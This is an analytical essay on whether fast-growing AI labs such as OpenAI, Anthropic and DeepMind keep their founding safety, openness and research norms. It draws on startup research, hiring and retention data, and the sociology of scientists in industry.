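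Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the entrepreneur Chris Yeh made the best-known case that very fast growth is worth the problems it causes in *Blitzscaling* (2018). They define blitzscaling as putting speed ahead of efficiency while the outcome is still uncertain. Their argument is about markets where the first company to become very large gains a lasting advantage, for example because each new user makes a service more valuable to the others. A company in such a market can recover later from wasting money and managing people badly, but it may never catch up if it arrives second. Hoffman and Yeh therefore advise founders to tolerate disorder and to leave many problems unsolved until they threaten the company's survival.

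Supporters of this view cite large companies that grew quickly and succeeded, while critics cite companies such as WeWork and Theranos, which hired aggressively before they had a workable business or product. Both sides can keep adding examples, so a study of many ordinary startups is more useful.

In *When do startups scale*, Lee and Kim (2024) define scaling as acquiring and committing resources to carry out the core business idea and expand the customer base. Companies don't announce when they start doing this, so Lee and Kim used the date of a startup's first job posting for a manager or a salesperson. The Strategic Management Society, which publishes the journal the study appeared in, explains that these hires commonly mark the start of scaling. The dataset contained 6.3 million job postings.

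Lee and Kim expected that scaling early would leave competitors less time to copy a startup's idea, but would also commit money and people before the startup knew whether the idea worked. The second effect seems to have been stronger, since startups that began to scale within their first year were 20 to 40% more likely to fail than those that waited. Lee told Knowledge at Wharton that investors in his own startup had urged him to move fast and avoid bureaucracy, and that the company failed because he followed their advice. He and Kim recommend that founders experiment until they are confident that customers want the product, and only then start to hire.

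Lee and Kim's finding is a correlation. Weak startups may scale early because their investors are impatient or because they have no better plan, in which case waiting would not have saved them. The finding also concerns when companies start to grow, not how fast they grow afterwards. OpenAI was nearly seven years old when it released ChatGPT, and the demand that followed left little doubt that people wanted the product, so the risk Lee and Kim identified mostly doesn't apply to OpenAI's growth since then.

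More importantly, company failure doesn't measure culture change. A lab that tripled in size every year and beat its competitors would be a success by Hoffman and Yeh's standard, even if it lost its founding norms. Their advice to postpone problems also has different consequences at a lab. When an ordinary startup ignores customer complaints or keeps messy accounts, most of the harm falls on the company, which can usually repair it. If a lab postpones securing its models or testing them for dangerous abilities, much of the harm could fall on other people, and it may be impossible to undo. Hoffman and Yeh discuss responsible blitzscaling near the end of the book, and they treat risks to a whole system as more serious than contained ones. A lab that took this distinction seriously would have to sort its problems into these two categories while growing too fast to examine them carefully.

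### A year inside OpenAI

French-Owen's account, published in July 2025, is among the most detailed descriptions of what very fast growth feels like inside a lab. He wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly". Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* quotes his list of what breaks, which includes how the company communicates, who reports to whom, and how it ships products, manages people and hires. Formal systems are supposed to handle most of these things, so his list suggests that OpenAI was outgrowing its systems about as fast as it could build them.

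He also wrote that nearly everyone in leadership was doing a drastically different job than two or three years earlier, as Futurism's *Moved Fast and Broke Things* reports. This makes Penrose's problem worse. The experienced managers she described knew how to run the firm and only lacked the time to teach others, whereas many of OpenAI's longest-serving people were themselves new to their roles.

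The code showed the same lack of common rules. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, quotes French-Owen describing a single large codebase, written mostly in Python, where software built for huge scale by ten-year Google veterans sat beside throwaway experiments by people fresh from their PhDs. Nobody enforced a company-wide style. Research on startups puts the move to structured management at between 50 and 100 employees, yet OpenAI still lacked this fairly basic engineering rule at 3,000. Nearly all startups may formalize as they grow, but they don't formalize every part of the company at the same time.

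Newcomers clearly brought habits with them, and in some parts of OpenAI they seem to have changed the company at least as much as it changed them. Hasnain's *Reflections on OpenAI* quotes a passage about a "very significant" flow of engineers from Meta to OpenAI. French-Owen thought that much of OpenAI's infrastructure resembled Meta's as a result, and that the company as a whole resembled early Meta, with a hugely popular app, immature infrastructure and a desire to move quickly. OpenAI had even built its own version of TAO, the system Meta uses to store its social network data.

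French-Owen's account also supports the idea that growing firms develop separate subcultures, for which the research on startups offers only weak evidence. Some teams sprinted constantly, others looked after long training runs, and others worked at a steady pace. French-Owen concluded that there was "no single OpenAI experience". A forecast about "OpenAI's culture" may therefore be too broad to test, and it would be better to forecast the norms of the teams that decide on launches.

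Some parts of the culture held. French-Owen described a company where good ideas could come from anyone and leaders rose mainly by having ideas and carrying them out. Skill at presentations or office politics mattered less than it might elsewhere. People were still willing to work extremely hard for a launch. French-Owen recalled working until 11 or midnight on most nights, and on most weekends, before the release of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a passage reproduced in an online discussion that Jarvis hosts. A sceptical reader in that discussion said the claim that OpenAI was very meritocratic set off "red flags". The scepticism is fair, since people who do well in a company tend to think it rewards merit.

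ChatGPT had also shaped how the company worked. According to Willison, French-Owen found that much of the code was organized around chat messages and conversations, and that engineers risked trouble if they ignored this. French-Owen compared the early OpenAI to Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bomb, and said that OpenAI's scientists and tinkerers had accidentally produced a hugely popular consumer app. He joined eight years after OpenAI's founding, so he didn't see its early days first-hand. But the code suggests that a company's first great success can shape it as much as its founders' intentions do.

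His account is one engineer's view of 13 months, and he had founded a startup, so he was probably more comfortable with disorder than most people. It is good evidence of what broke during that period, but much weaker evidence of what had already changed before he came.

Even so, OpenAI hardly had to teach the norms that he saw survive, because engineers from Meta and other startups already believed in moving quickly and letting the best idea win. In the invented example, this would mean that recruits arrived with a score close to the early staff's, and a company can triple in size without losing a norm like that. Few technology companies teach their engineers to hold back a finished product because of a worrying test result. A lab that wants this norm has to find recruits who already believe in it or persuade them after they arrive.

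## Does a founding staff motivated by safety keep its norms as the lab grows?

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly, and most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of researchers and policy specialists who worry about dangerous AI, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a Fortune article (Nolan, 2026). All seven founders were still there when the company went public in November 2026 with more than 5,000 employees. If the founders' motives can protect a norm of caution during very fast growth, the effect should be visible at Anthropic. OpenAI is a useful comparison because it also began with many people who feared advanced AI, and a large number of them have left.

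### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organization's character comes from the people in it, and that three processes make those people more alike over time. Job seekers favor organizations whose goals resemble their own (attraction). The organization hires the applicants who seem to fit (selection). Recruits who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). The cycle begins with the founders' goals, so a company should fill with people who resemble its founders.

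Schneider and three colleagues tested part of this in 1998 with personality data on about 13,000 managers in 142 organizations. Managers in the same organization resembled one another more than chance would explain. But personality is different from a norm, and data from a single point in time can't show which of the three processes produced the resemblance.

The cycle gives Anthropic's founding norms a good chance of lasting. People who worry about AI still apply to work there. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he took a job helping to design Claude's character after nearly seven years at a foundation that studied the risks of advanced AI. By then Anthropic had more than 2,000 employees, over 20 times as many as at the start of 2023. The founders are also still in charge, and in the Stanford study of Silicon Valley startups, firms still run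 by a founder were much more likely to have kept their original model. Dario Amodei made the same argument at the stock market debut, saying that an obsession with safety had been in the company's DNA from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

However, Schneider's cycle preserves the organization as applicants currently see it, which may no longer be what the founders intended. In 2021 Anthropic had a safety team and no product, so it had little to offer anyone who didn't care about safety. On its first day of trading, the stock market valued it at about $1.76 trillion. A company like that attracts people who want money, prestige or interesting technical work, and many of them would be happy at any leading lab. It also needs different people. SignalFire (2026), the venture capital firm's yearly report on hiring, finds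 that the mix of jobs at six AI labs is converging with that of large technology companies, especially in sales, marketing and design.

Attrition can also weaken the founders' norms if people who joined for the original purpose leave faster than others. In an invented example, half of a lab's staff joined because of safety, and they leave at 20% a year while everyone else leaves at 10%. If the lab replaces nobody, the safety-motivated share falls from 50% to 47% after one year and 41% after three. Suppose instead that everyone leaves at the same rate but the lab grows as fast as Anthropic has recently, so that newcomers make up 67% of staff after a year. If only a quarter of those newcomers joined because of safety, the share falls to 33% in that year. In a fast-growing lab, then, recruits' motives change the safety-motivated share much more than selective exit does. Selective exit does harm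 mainly when the people who leave had authority, such as the head of a safety team who could delay a launch.

### What happened at microfinance lenders

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. They have to help poor customers and cover their costs, so they faced a conflict between social purpose and commercial pressure decades before AI labs did.

In 2010 Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two Bolivian lenders, BancoSol and Caja Los Andes, both commercial companies that had grown out of nonprofits in the 1990s. BancoSol hired people who already had useful skills, some from banking and others from social work and similar fields, and managers relied on a shared commitment to the mission to unite them. The two groups came to distrust each other, and the conflict damaged the bank's operations. Los Andes hired mostly new graduates with little work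 experience and no strong loyalty to either banking or social work. It trained them at length and taught them to take pride in lending well. It had far less internal conflict and kept its commercial and social aims in balance.

Training beginners, as Los Andes did, takes a long time. A lab that doubles or triples in size every year can hardly do the same. Like BancoSol, the labs have mostly recruited experienced people, in their case from other technology companies. But they could still teach norms the way Los Andes did, by drilling recruits in how to run a safety test, whom to tell about a bad result and who can stop a release, as well as telling them why safety matters. Two lenders are a small sample, and they differed in more than their hiring.

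Also in 2010, Roy Mersland and Reidar Øystein Strøm studied mission drift in a much larger group of lenders, using 11 years of data from many countries. Their main measure was average loan size, since larger loans usually go to less poor customers. They also checked whether lenders had moved toward cities, toward loans to individuals instead of groups, or away from women. Across the industry, average loan size had not risen, and lenders had not generally moved toward individual loans or urban customers. But lenders tended to make larger loans as their average profits and costs rose.

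Age and growth therefore did not automatically cause drift, at least among lenders that rating agencies had assessed, which were probably better run than most. Rising costs pushed lenders toward richer customers, and AI labs have extremely high costs. Drift is also easier to study in lenders than in labs, because every lender records loan size and no lab publishes a comparable measure of caution.

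### Who left OpenAI

OpenAI has lost safety-minded staff in two main waves. The first, in 2020 and 2021, included Dario and Daniela Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan that the group doubted that OpenAI paid enough attention to safety and that its leaders were fit to control such a powerful technology.

Personal conflict, as well as safety, contributed to the group's departure from OpenAI. Keach Hagey, a biographer of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation but also found personal slights and power struggles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. Much of the friction was between Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, who had known each other for years. Brockman was a friend of Dario's sister Daniela from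 the payments company Stripe, spent time at the house the siblings shared with others, and tried to recruit Dario for OpenAI's founding team in 2015, according to To Vima. It is impossible to say how many of the group would have left over safety alone.

The second wave of departures from OpenAI came in 2024. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a founder and the chief scientist, left in May. They had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up less than a year earlier to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team after they left. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time. John Schulman, another founder, left for Anthropic in August to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Miles Brundage, who advised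 the company on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October, and Lilian Weng, a vice president for safety, left in November.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI that spring, told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had cut the number of people there working on the long-term risks of AI from about 30 to about 16. At OpenAI's ordinary departure rate of roughly 18% a year, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a full year, so losing about 14 in several months is well above normal. Kokotajlo is not a neutral source, and the number depends on who counts as working on long-term risk. Still, this is fairly good evidence of selective exit, and it is better than the Stanford data because several of those who left gave their reasons. Leike's account also suggests that priorities changed before people left, which the Stanford researchers couldn't establish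 in their own study.

The 14 people were about 1% of OpenAI's staff. Their departure could hardly have changed the average employee's view of safety, but it removed several of the people who had the standing to argue for a delay.

By August 2024, three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained: Altman, Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba. That count overstates the loss of safety-minded leaders, since some founders left early for other reasons. Andrej Karpathy went to Tesla in 2017, and Elon Musk left the board in 2018 after a struggle for control of the organization. OpenAI has had a founder as chief executive since 2019, so by the logic of the Stanford study its original organizational model should have been fairly stable. But its founders disagreed about how to weigh caution against speed, and the company has followed the views of those who stayed.

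All seven of Anthropic's founders have stayed, and they control the company through a special voting share, so an imposed change of leadership is much less likely there. But founders who stay can still change their minds about a norm. In 2026, with all seven still at the company, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures.

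### How many people stay

Two data firms have published figures that allow a comparison between labs. SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many hires were still at each company after two years. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that counted how many researchers and engineers each lab hired for every one who left. Zeki used public information gathered in August 2026 on 20,900 people at 10 companies and excluded managers, executives and sales staff.

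| Company | Hires still there after two years (SignalFire, May 2025) | Technical hires per departure (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64%, whole company | 3 in 2025 |

Anthropic's well-known 80% retention rate covers only people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 by The Information's count, so the group probably numbered around 100. At that size, two more departures would have erased its lead over DeepMind. These recruits were also the most likely to have joined because of safety, and the figure doesn't cover the several thousand people hired since. SignalFire's 2026 report gives no new retention figures for individual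 labs.

The rate is good but not extraordinary. Anthropic's loss of about 11% a year compares with about 9% among software engineers at large technology companies, according to SignalFire's 2026 report. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because recent hires usually leave more often than established staff and the 2026 job market gave engineers less reason to move.

Zeki's ratios need some adjustment, since a company that grows faster will make more hires per departure even if its staff are no happier. With a continuous growth rate *r* and a yearly exit rate *d*, a company hires at a rate of *r* + *d*, so the ratio of hires to departures is *R* = (*r* + *d*)/*d*, and therefore

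*d* = *r*/(*R* − 1).

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022 and 97% at OpenAI, or continuous rates of 0.92 and 0.68. Combined with the 2025 ratios of 22 hires per departure at Anthropic and 5.7 at OpenAI, these rates imply that about 4% of staff leave Anthropic each year and 14% leave OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept its exit rate but grown as fast as Anthropic, it would have made only about 7 hires per departure. So most of the difference between the labs' ratios comes from OpenAI's higher exit rate, not its slower growth. The estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025 alone.

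Few people leave Anthropic, so attrition, the third part of Schneider's cycle, has done little to shape its staff. The company therefore depends on attracting and selecting the right people.

High retention is also weak evidence of commitment to safety, because money explains it about as well. TechRepublic reports that Amodei refused to match the enormous salaries Meta offered a small group of researchers in 2025. People who turned Meta down therefore gave up a certain gain, but they kept stock that was rising very fast. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that stock in companies about to go public was one reason their colleagues were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic. A quarter of those who left DeepMind's technical staff in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, employees will find it easier to sell and leave, so retention in 2027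 and 2028 should be better evidence of why they stayed.

### How Anthropic selects and teaches its staff

Anthropic has asked recruits about their motives since its early days. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls that a recruiter asked him whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had done. His account covers October 2022 to May 2023, and he reconstructed the conversations from memory.

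Every candidate at Anthropic now has a culture interview with an employee nominated by the company, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an August article for Axios on the company's hiring. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said the questions differ because interviewers get suggested questions but no complete script. Candidates also describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

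Accounts differ on how old the stock question is. Two former employees said it had not been part of the process before, while posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, show candidates discussing it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said there has been a culture interview "since day one". These accounts are compatible if the company added the question to an existing interview fairly recently, probably when its stock became valuable enough to attract people for the wrong reasons.

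Dario Amodei seems to share that worry. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in a February 2026 interview, he said that culture took up to 40% of his time and that everyone at Anthropic had faith that their colleagues were there for the right reason. By August, a source had told Mills that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were there for the right reason. The two statements don't necessarily contradict each other, since the first was a public remark, the second was a second-hand account of a private doubt, and the company had hired a great many people in between.

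The time he spends on culture goes largely into communication. Every two weeks he gives the company an hour-long talk, jokingly called a "Dario Vision Quest" by staff, from a three- or four-page document on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. He also answers employees' questions on Slack. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), summarizing a Washington Post article, also mentions essays and long memos. The 40% figure is his own estimate and measures effort rather than results.

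Talks and memos are good at spreading beliefs, and according to the summary on Slashdot, Amodei's output established "a constellation of beliefs" at the company. But employees can share beliefs about what AI will be able to do without being committed to safety. Someone who expects AI to make great discoveries within a few years might want to slow down, get there first, or buy stock in an AI company. To measure safety norms, a staff poll would have to ask about conflicts between aims, such as how many weeks an employee would delay a major release over an unexplained test result. It would also have to compare the answers of veterans and newcomers.

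### Signs of strain

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. This fits the theory that newcomers dilute founding norms. But five people are a small sample, former employees are more likely than current ones to be dissatisfied, and a company that struggled "at times" may have recovered.

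The best-known departure is that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his stock there would have vested.

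In a second *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and he thought that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's safety norms had already changed. It does show that in 2026 the company was still hiring people who cared enough about safety to give up a lot of money for it, and that at least one of them didn't want to stay.

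He also doesn't fit the usual picture of selective exit, in which veterans leave because the company has changed. Four months is too short to see much change. He may have expected a more cautious company than the one he found, which could happen often at a lab whose reputation dates from when it was much smaller.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). If employees had come to see such criticism as disloyal, a senior manager would probably have kept quiet. Amodei was more defensive, saying in a television interview that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res,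 2026).

### The company's reply

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and wanted to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Amodei made the case at greater length in an October 2026 public reply to Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, its weaker safety commitments, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws.

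Amodei agreed that the company had made some mistakes, including in how it handled the bill. He called the computing deals ordinary business and argued that a responsible company has much more influence on other companies if it is at the frontier. He then listed actions that he said had lost Anthropic money or political support over the previous year. They included its backing for the California AI safety law SB 53, its strict safeguards against biological weapons, its delay of the Mythos model, its dispute with the US military and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list.

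A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its norms than its mission statement. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, accepts that its sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them. He calls its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Mills points out that it isn't clear whether the military dispute and the limits on Mythos reduced revenue at all. Anthropic's app reached the top of the US download charts after the dispute.

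Even if every item on the list involved a sacrifice, most are decisions by the founders and a few senior managers. The list is good evidence that these leaders still have their original priorities, at least in part, but much weaker evidence about how newer teams behave when no founder is involved.

### Can an interview find people who care about safety?

Anthropic's interview has to identify such people in advance, and candidates have strong reasons to beat it. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. Mills reports that Aline Lerner, who runs an interview-preparation company, told Bloomberg the expense makes sense if it raises a person's salary by $200,000. Coaching also covers technical interviews, but candidates can easily rehearse an answer about values once the question is online.

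Simple arithmetic shows how much coaching could matter. Let *p* be the share of applicants who really are committed to safety, *s* the share of them who pass the interview, and *f* the share of other applicants who pass. Among those who pass, the committed share is

*ps*/(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose 40% of applicants are committed, and 90% of them pass the interview. If 30% of the others also pass, 67% of those who pass are committed, compared with 40% if the company hired without the interview. If coaching raises the pass rate of the others to 80%, the figure falls to 43%, barely better than hiring without the interview. The company would see only that more candidates were giving good answers.

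The stock question may screen out some honest people. One candidate wrote on Blind that they told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Almost nobody would be happy about losing that much money, so an interviewer who rewards people for claiming otherwise will favor those who are exceptionally committed and those who lie well. An answer about a past moral quandary is probably harder to fake, particularly if the interviewer asks for details and checks them with people who were there.

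A promise is harder to fake if keeping it costs the candidate money. A binding pledge to give away two-thirds of one's equity deters people who came for the money much more than people who already meant to donate it. But the deterrent weakens as the company becomes more valuable. Someone with $3 million of stock keeps $1 million after the pledge, which may still be more than another employer would offer. The pledge also selects for generosity, and a generous engineer may be as impatient to launch as anyone else.

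Anthropic could test whether its interview measures commitment by comparing interviewers' ratings with what recruits did later. If it does, recruits with higher ratings should be more likely to report problems in their own projects and to support delays that hurt their own team. This correlation should be as strong among people hired after the stock question became public as among those hired before. If it has weakened while average ratings have risen, candidates have probably learned how to pass. Because the test covers only people Anthropic hired, it would miss good candidates who were turned away, but it would be enough to detect coaching.

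Retention would be a misleading test of whether a lab has kept its safety norms. Coxon presumably passed the culture interview, and he left because he took the risks so seriously. If a lab hires people who care about safety and then disappoints them, its turnover will rise, while a lab whose staff joined for the stock may keep nearly all of them until they can sell their shares.

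## Do scientists hold on to research norms inside a growing company?

Academic training teaches scientists to publish what they find, choose their own problems and report unwelcome results, and they bring these norms with them when they join an AI lab. Fast hiring does little to weaken norms that recruits already hold, so a large scientific staff could give the labs a protection against culture change that ordinary startups lack. Reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this protection is uneven. Openness has weakened most clearly, some researchers still have considerable freedom to choose their work, and candor about risk has led to open disputes.

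### Colleagues outside the company

Professional identity is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from their occupation. Scientists base theirs largely on the opinion of other scientists, most of whom work elsewhere. Scientists in a company therefore answer both to managers, who decide their pay, and to outside peers, who decide their reputation.

In 1957 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner distinguished "cosmopolitans," who care most about their field and their peers' approval, from "locals," who care most about their employer. An organization needs cosmopolitans for their expertise and locals for their loyalty. Gouldner also divided locals into types, including the "dedicated," who believe in the organization's distinctive ideology and worry about the integrity of its values, and the "true bureaucrats," who worry about the organization's security.

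Someone who joins Anthropic because of its stated mission is closer to a dedicated local than to a cosmopolitan, even if that person has a doctorate. When a lab restricts publication, a cosmopolitan will probably object, but a dedicated local may accept the restriction if leaders explain that published methods help careless competitors.

Glaser (1963) argued that one person could be loyal to both science and an employer, though many researchers treated the two loyalties as opposites. He reanalyzed a 1952 survey of all 332 resident researchers at a large government organization for basic medical research. About 56% of them said that freedom to pursue their own ideas and contributing to basic knowledge were both of the utmost importance. Compared with the others, these scientists spent more hours on their own research without taking time from their other duties, and more of them felt a strong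 sense of belonging to the organization.

Glaser's explanation was that the organization and the profession had the same goal. In industrial laboratories, which exist to develop products, the goals conflict and scientists have to choose. He offered this as a suggestion, not a test, because the data were old and his measures crude. Patterson, in *Cosmopolitan-Local*, went further and treated loyalty to the organization and loyalty to the profession as independent, so a person can have a lot of both or very little of either.

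DeepMind began close to Glaser's favorable case. Sifted, a news site about European startups, quotes someone recalling that the early premise was "you'd only be researching", with no need to make money. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to the same article. If Glaser was right, DeepMind's scientists could be loyal to both the company and their field without much strain until products became a main goal.

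In *Scientists in industry*, William Kornhauser (1962) described a conflict between companies, which want to direct research toward their own ends, and scientists, who want to direct themselves. They clash over goals, supervision, rewards and influence. Kornhauser expected neither side to win outright. Companies and scientists worked out compromises, such as putting a scientist in charge of other scientists, or creating a separate career ladder so that good researchers could earn more without becoming managers. *The Management of Scientific Manpower* describes the same conflict. Managers see control as a way to limit individual behavior for the sake of the firm's objectives, while industrial scientists think it should leave them room for independence.

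This account implies that growth should lead scientists and the company to bargain over research norms, rather than simply eliminating them. The outcome should depend on how much each side wants a given norm and what it can offer in exchange.

### How much is freedom to publish worth?

In 2004 the economist Scott Stern tested whether scientists accept lower pay in return for more scientific freedom. He studied postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers, so that he could compare offers to the same person. Comparing salaries across different scientists wouldn't answer the question, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

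An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that employers offer a strong biologist $200,000 for a job without publishing rights and $180,000 for one with them. A weaker biologist gets offers of $150,000 and $135,000. Each of them would give up 10% to publish. But if the strong biologist takes the $180,000 job and the weaker one takes the $150,000 job, a survey of salaries will show that people who publish earn 20% more. In simplified form, Stern's method estimates

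ln *w* = *a* + *bP*,

where *w* is the salary in an offer, *P* is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't, and *a* takes a separate value for each scientist, which absorbs everything about that person that all employers reward. In the example, *b* is ln 0.9, or about −0.11.

Stern found that the more scientific a job offer was, the less it paid. This held when he excluded academic jobs, but it appeared only when he compared offers made to the same person. He concluded that scientists accept lower salaries to be scientists. If this applied equally to everyone, a lab that restricted publication would have to raise every researcher's salary to compensate.

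Scientists differ in how much they value publishing. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some were unwilling to give up publishing, while others would do so for little extra pay. In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of the research based on 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach described industrial research jobs that differed only in publishing opportunities and asked for the lowest salary each person would accept. A significant share cared little about publishing, and a few seemed to regard it as a burden.

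A company can therefore keep its research secret cheaply if it hires the right people. Suppose nine researchers would want 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 15, 25, 40 and 60% more pay to give up publishing, and a tenth would refuse at any salary. A secretive lab that needs four of them can hire them by offering everyone 5% more. If it needs eight, it has to offer 40% more. So growth should make secrecy more expensive, because a bigger lab has to recruit people who care more about publishing.

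The same survey found that more able scientists asked for more money to give up publishing, because they wanted to publish more. *The Price of Silence* concludes that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. The frontier labs seem to contradict this, since they recruit some of the most sought-after scientists while withholding much of their best work. Very high pay may explain this, or these scientists may get something in return that the survey held constant, such as the chance to work on the most capable models.

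People who choose industry also differ from those who stay in universities. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who preferred industrial jobs had a weaker "taste for science" and cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred academic jobs. Some norms that a lab seems to have weakened may therefore never have been strong among its recruits.

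Henry Sauermann and Paula Stephan questioned the sharp contrast between universities and companies. They used survey data from more than 5,000 life and physical scientists in both sectors to compare the kind of research people did, their independence and pay, what they wanted from their work, and how they disclosed results. They found significant differences, but concluded that the usual picture of two conflicting systems exaggerates them and overlooks how much scientists vary within each sector. Publishing was normal for industrial scientists in both their data and Stern's, so a lab that restricts papers departs from the habits of other science-based companies as well as those of universities.

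### Fewer secrets for competitors

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists said the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Managers could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher who told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use ..." Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and nearly all large language models, including those of Google's competitors, use the design it describes.

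According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, a blog post about the report, DeepMind defended the rules by arguing that telling researchers early what they could publish saved them wasted effort. The lab also said it still published hundreds of papers a year. But DeepMind more than doubled in size between 2023 and 2025, partly through transfers, so a constant number of papers would mean fewer than half as many per employee. The count also doesn't show which papers went unpublished.

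Even a six-month delay can hurt a scientist, because a rival who publishes the same idea in that time gets most of the credit. The policy therefore reduces the outside recognition that, in Glaser's account, keeps scientists motivated.

This change can't be attributed to growth alone. Google had learned from ChatGPT's success how much a competitor could gain from its published research, and the merger with Google Brain made DeepMind responsible for Google's main AI models. A lab that hadn't grown might well have done the same under those conditions. The restrictions fit the startup pattern in which commercial aims become more important, but they are weak evidence that newcomers weakened a norm of openness, since the pressure seems to have come from leadership.

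Secrecy also exists between teams. French-Owen, the engineer who described a year inside OpenAI, wrote that he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and that the company had several Slack workspaces with different permissions. His is only one account, but it suggests a problem separate from limits on publication. Hundreds of capable colleagues can still check a paper that stays inside a company. If most of them can't see the work either, errors are more likely to survive, and newcomers have fewer chances to learn how careful researchers handle a doubtful result.

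A lab that becomes less open is not necessarily becoming less cautious. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Under that reasoning, a lab could stop publishing its training methods while telling the public more about the dangers of its models. A forecast that treats all publishing as one norm would miss this difference.

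### Who chooses the problems?

Researchers' freedom to choose problems survived better than openness, at least at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. When French-Owen arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, he learned there wasn't one. He wrote that a colleague advised him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive", and that researchers were unlikely to work on problems they found boring. Three or four groups had built prototypes similar to Codex before the company launched it. This duplication suggests that managers' plans had not fully replaced researchers' judgment.

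A company gives up less by letting researchers choose their own problems than by letting them publish. A paper that reveals a training method helps every competitor, whereas if a researcher picks an odd problem, the lab mostly loses that person's time. Managers also often can't tell which ideas will work, which gives them a reason to let specialists choose.

Researchers at an AI lab may need thousands of chips to test an idea, while a mathematician can work on an unpopular problem with a pen. Whoever allocates the chips can therefore control which problems get studied without forbidding any. Jan Leike's team at OpenAI was free to study safety, but when he left in 2024, he wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

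Several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, give researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", which Bell Labs used long before them. With a shared title, an engineer can propose a research idea without seeming to step outside the job. The title also reflects how much research and engineering overlap when an experiment requires a huge software system. Other companies once used a separate career ladder for scientists as a compromise, and a shared title is the opposite approach. Scientists without a distinct status have less basis for claiming special rights, such as the right to publish.

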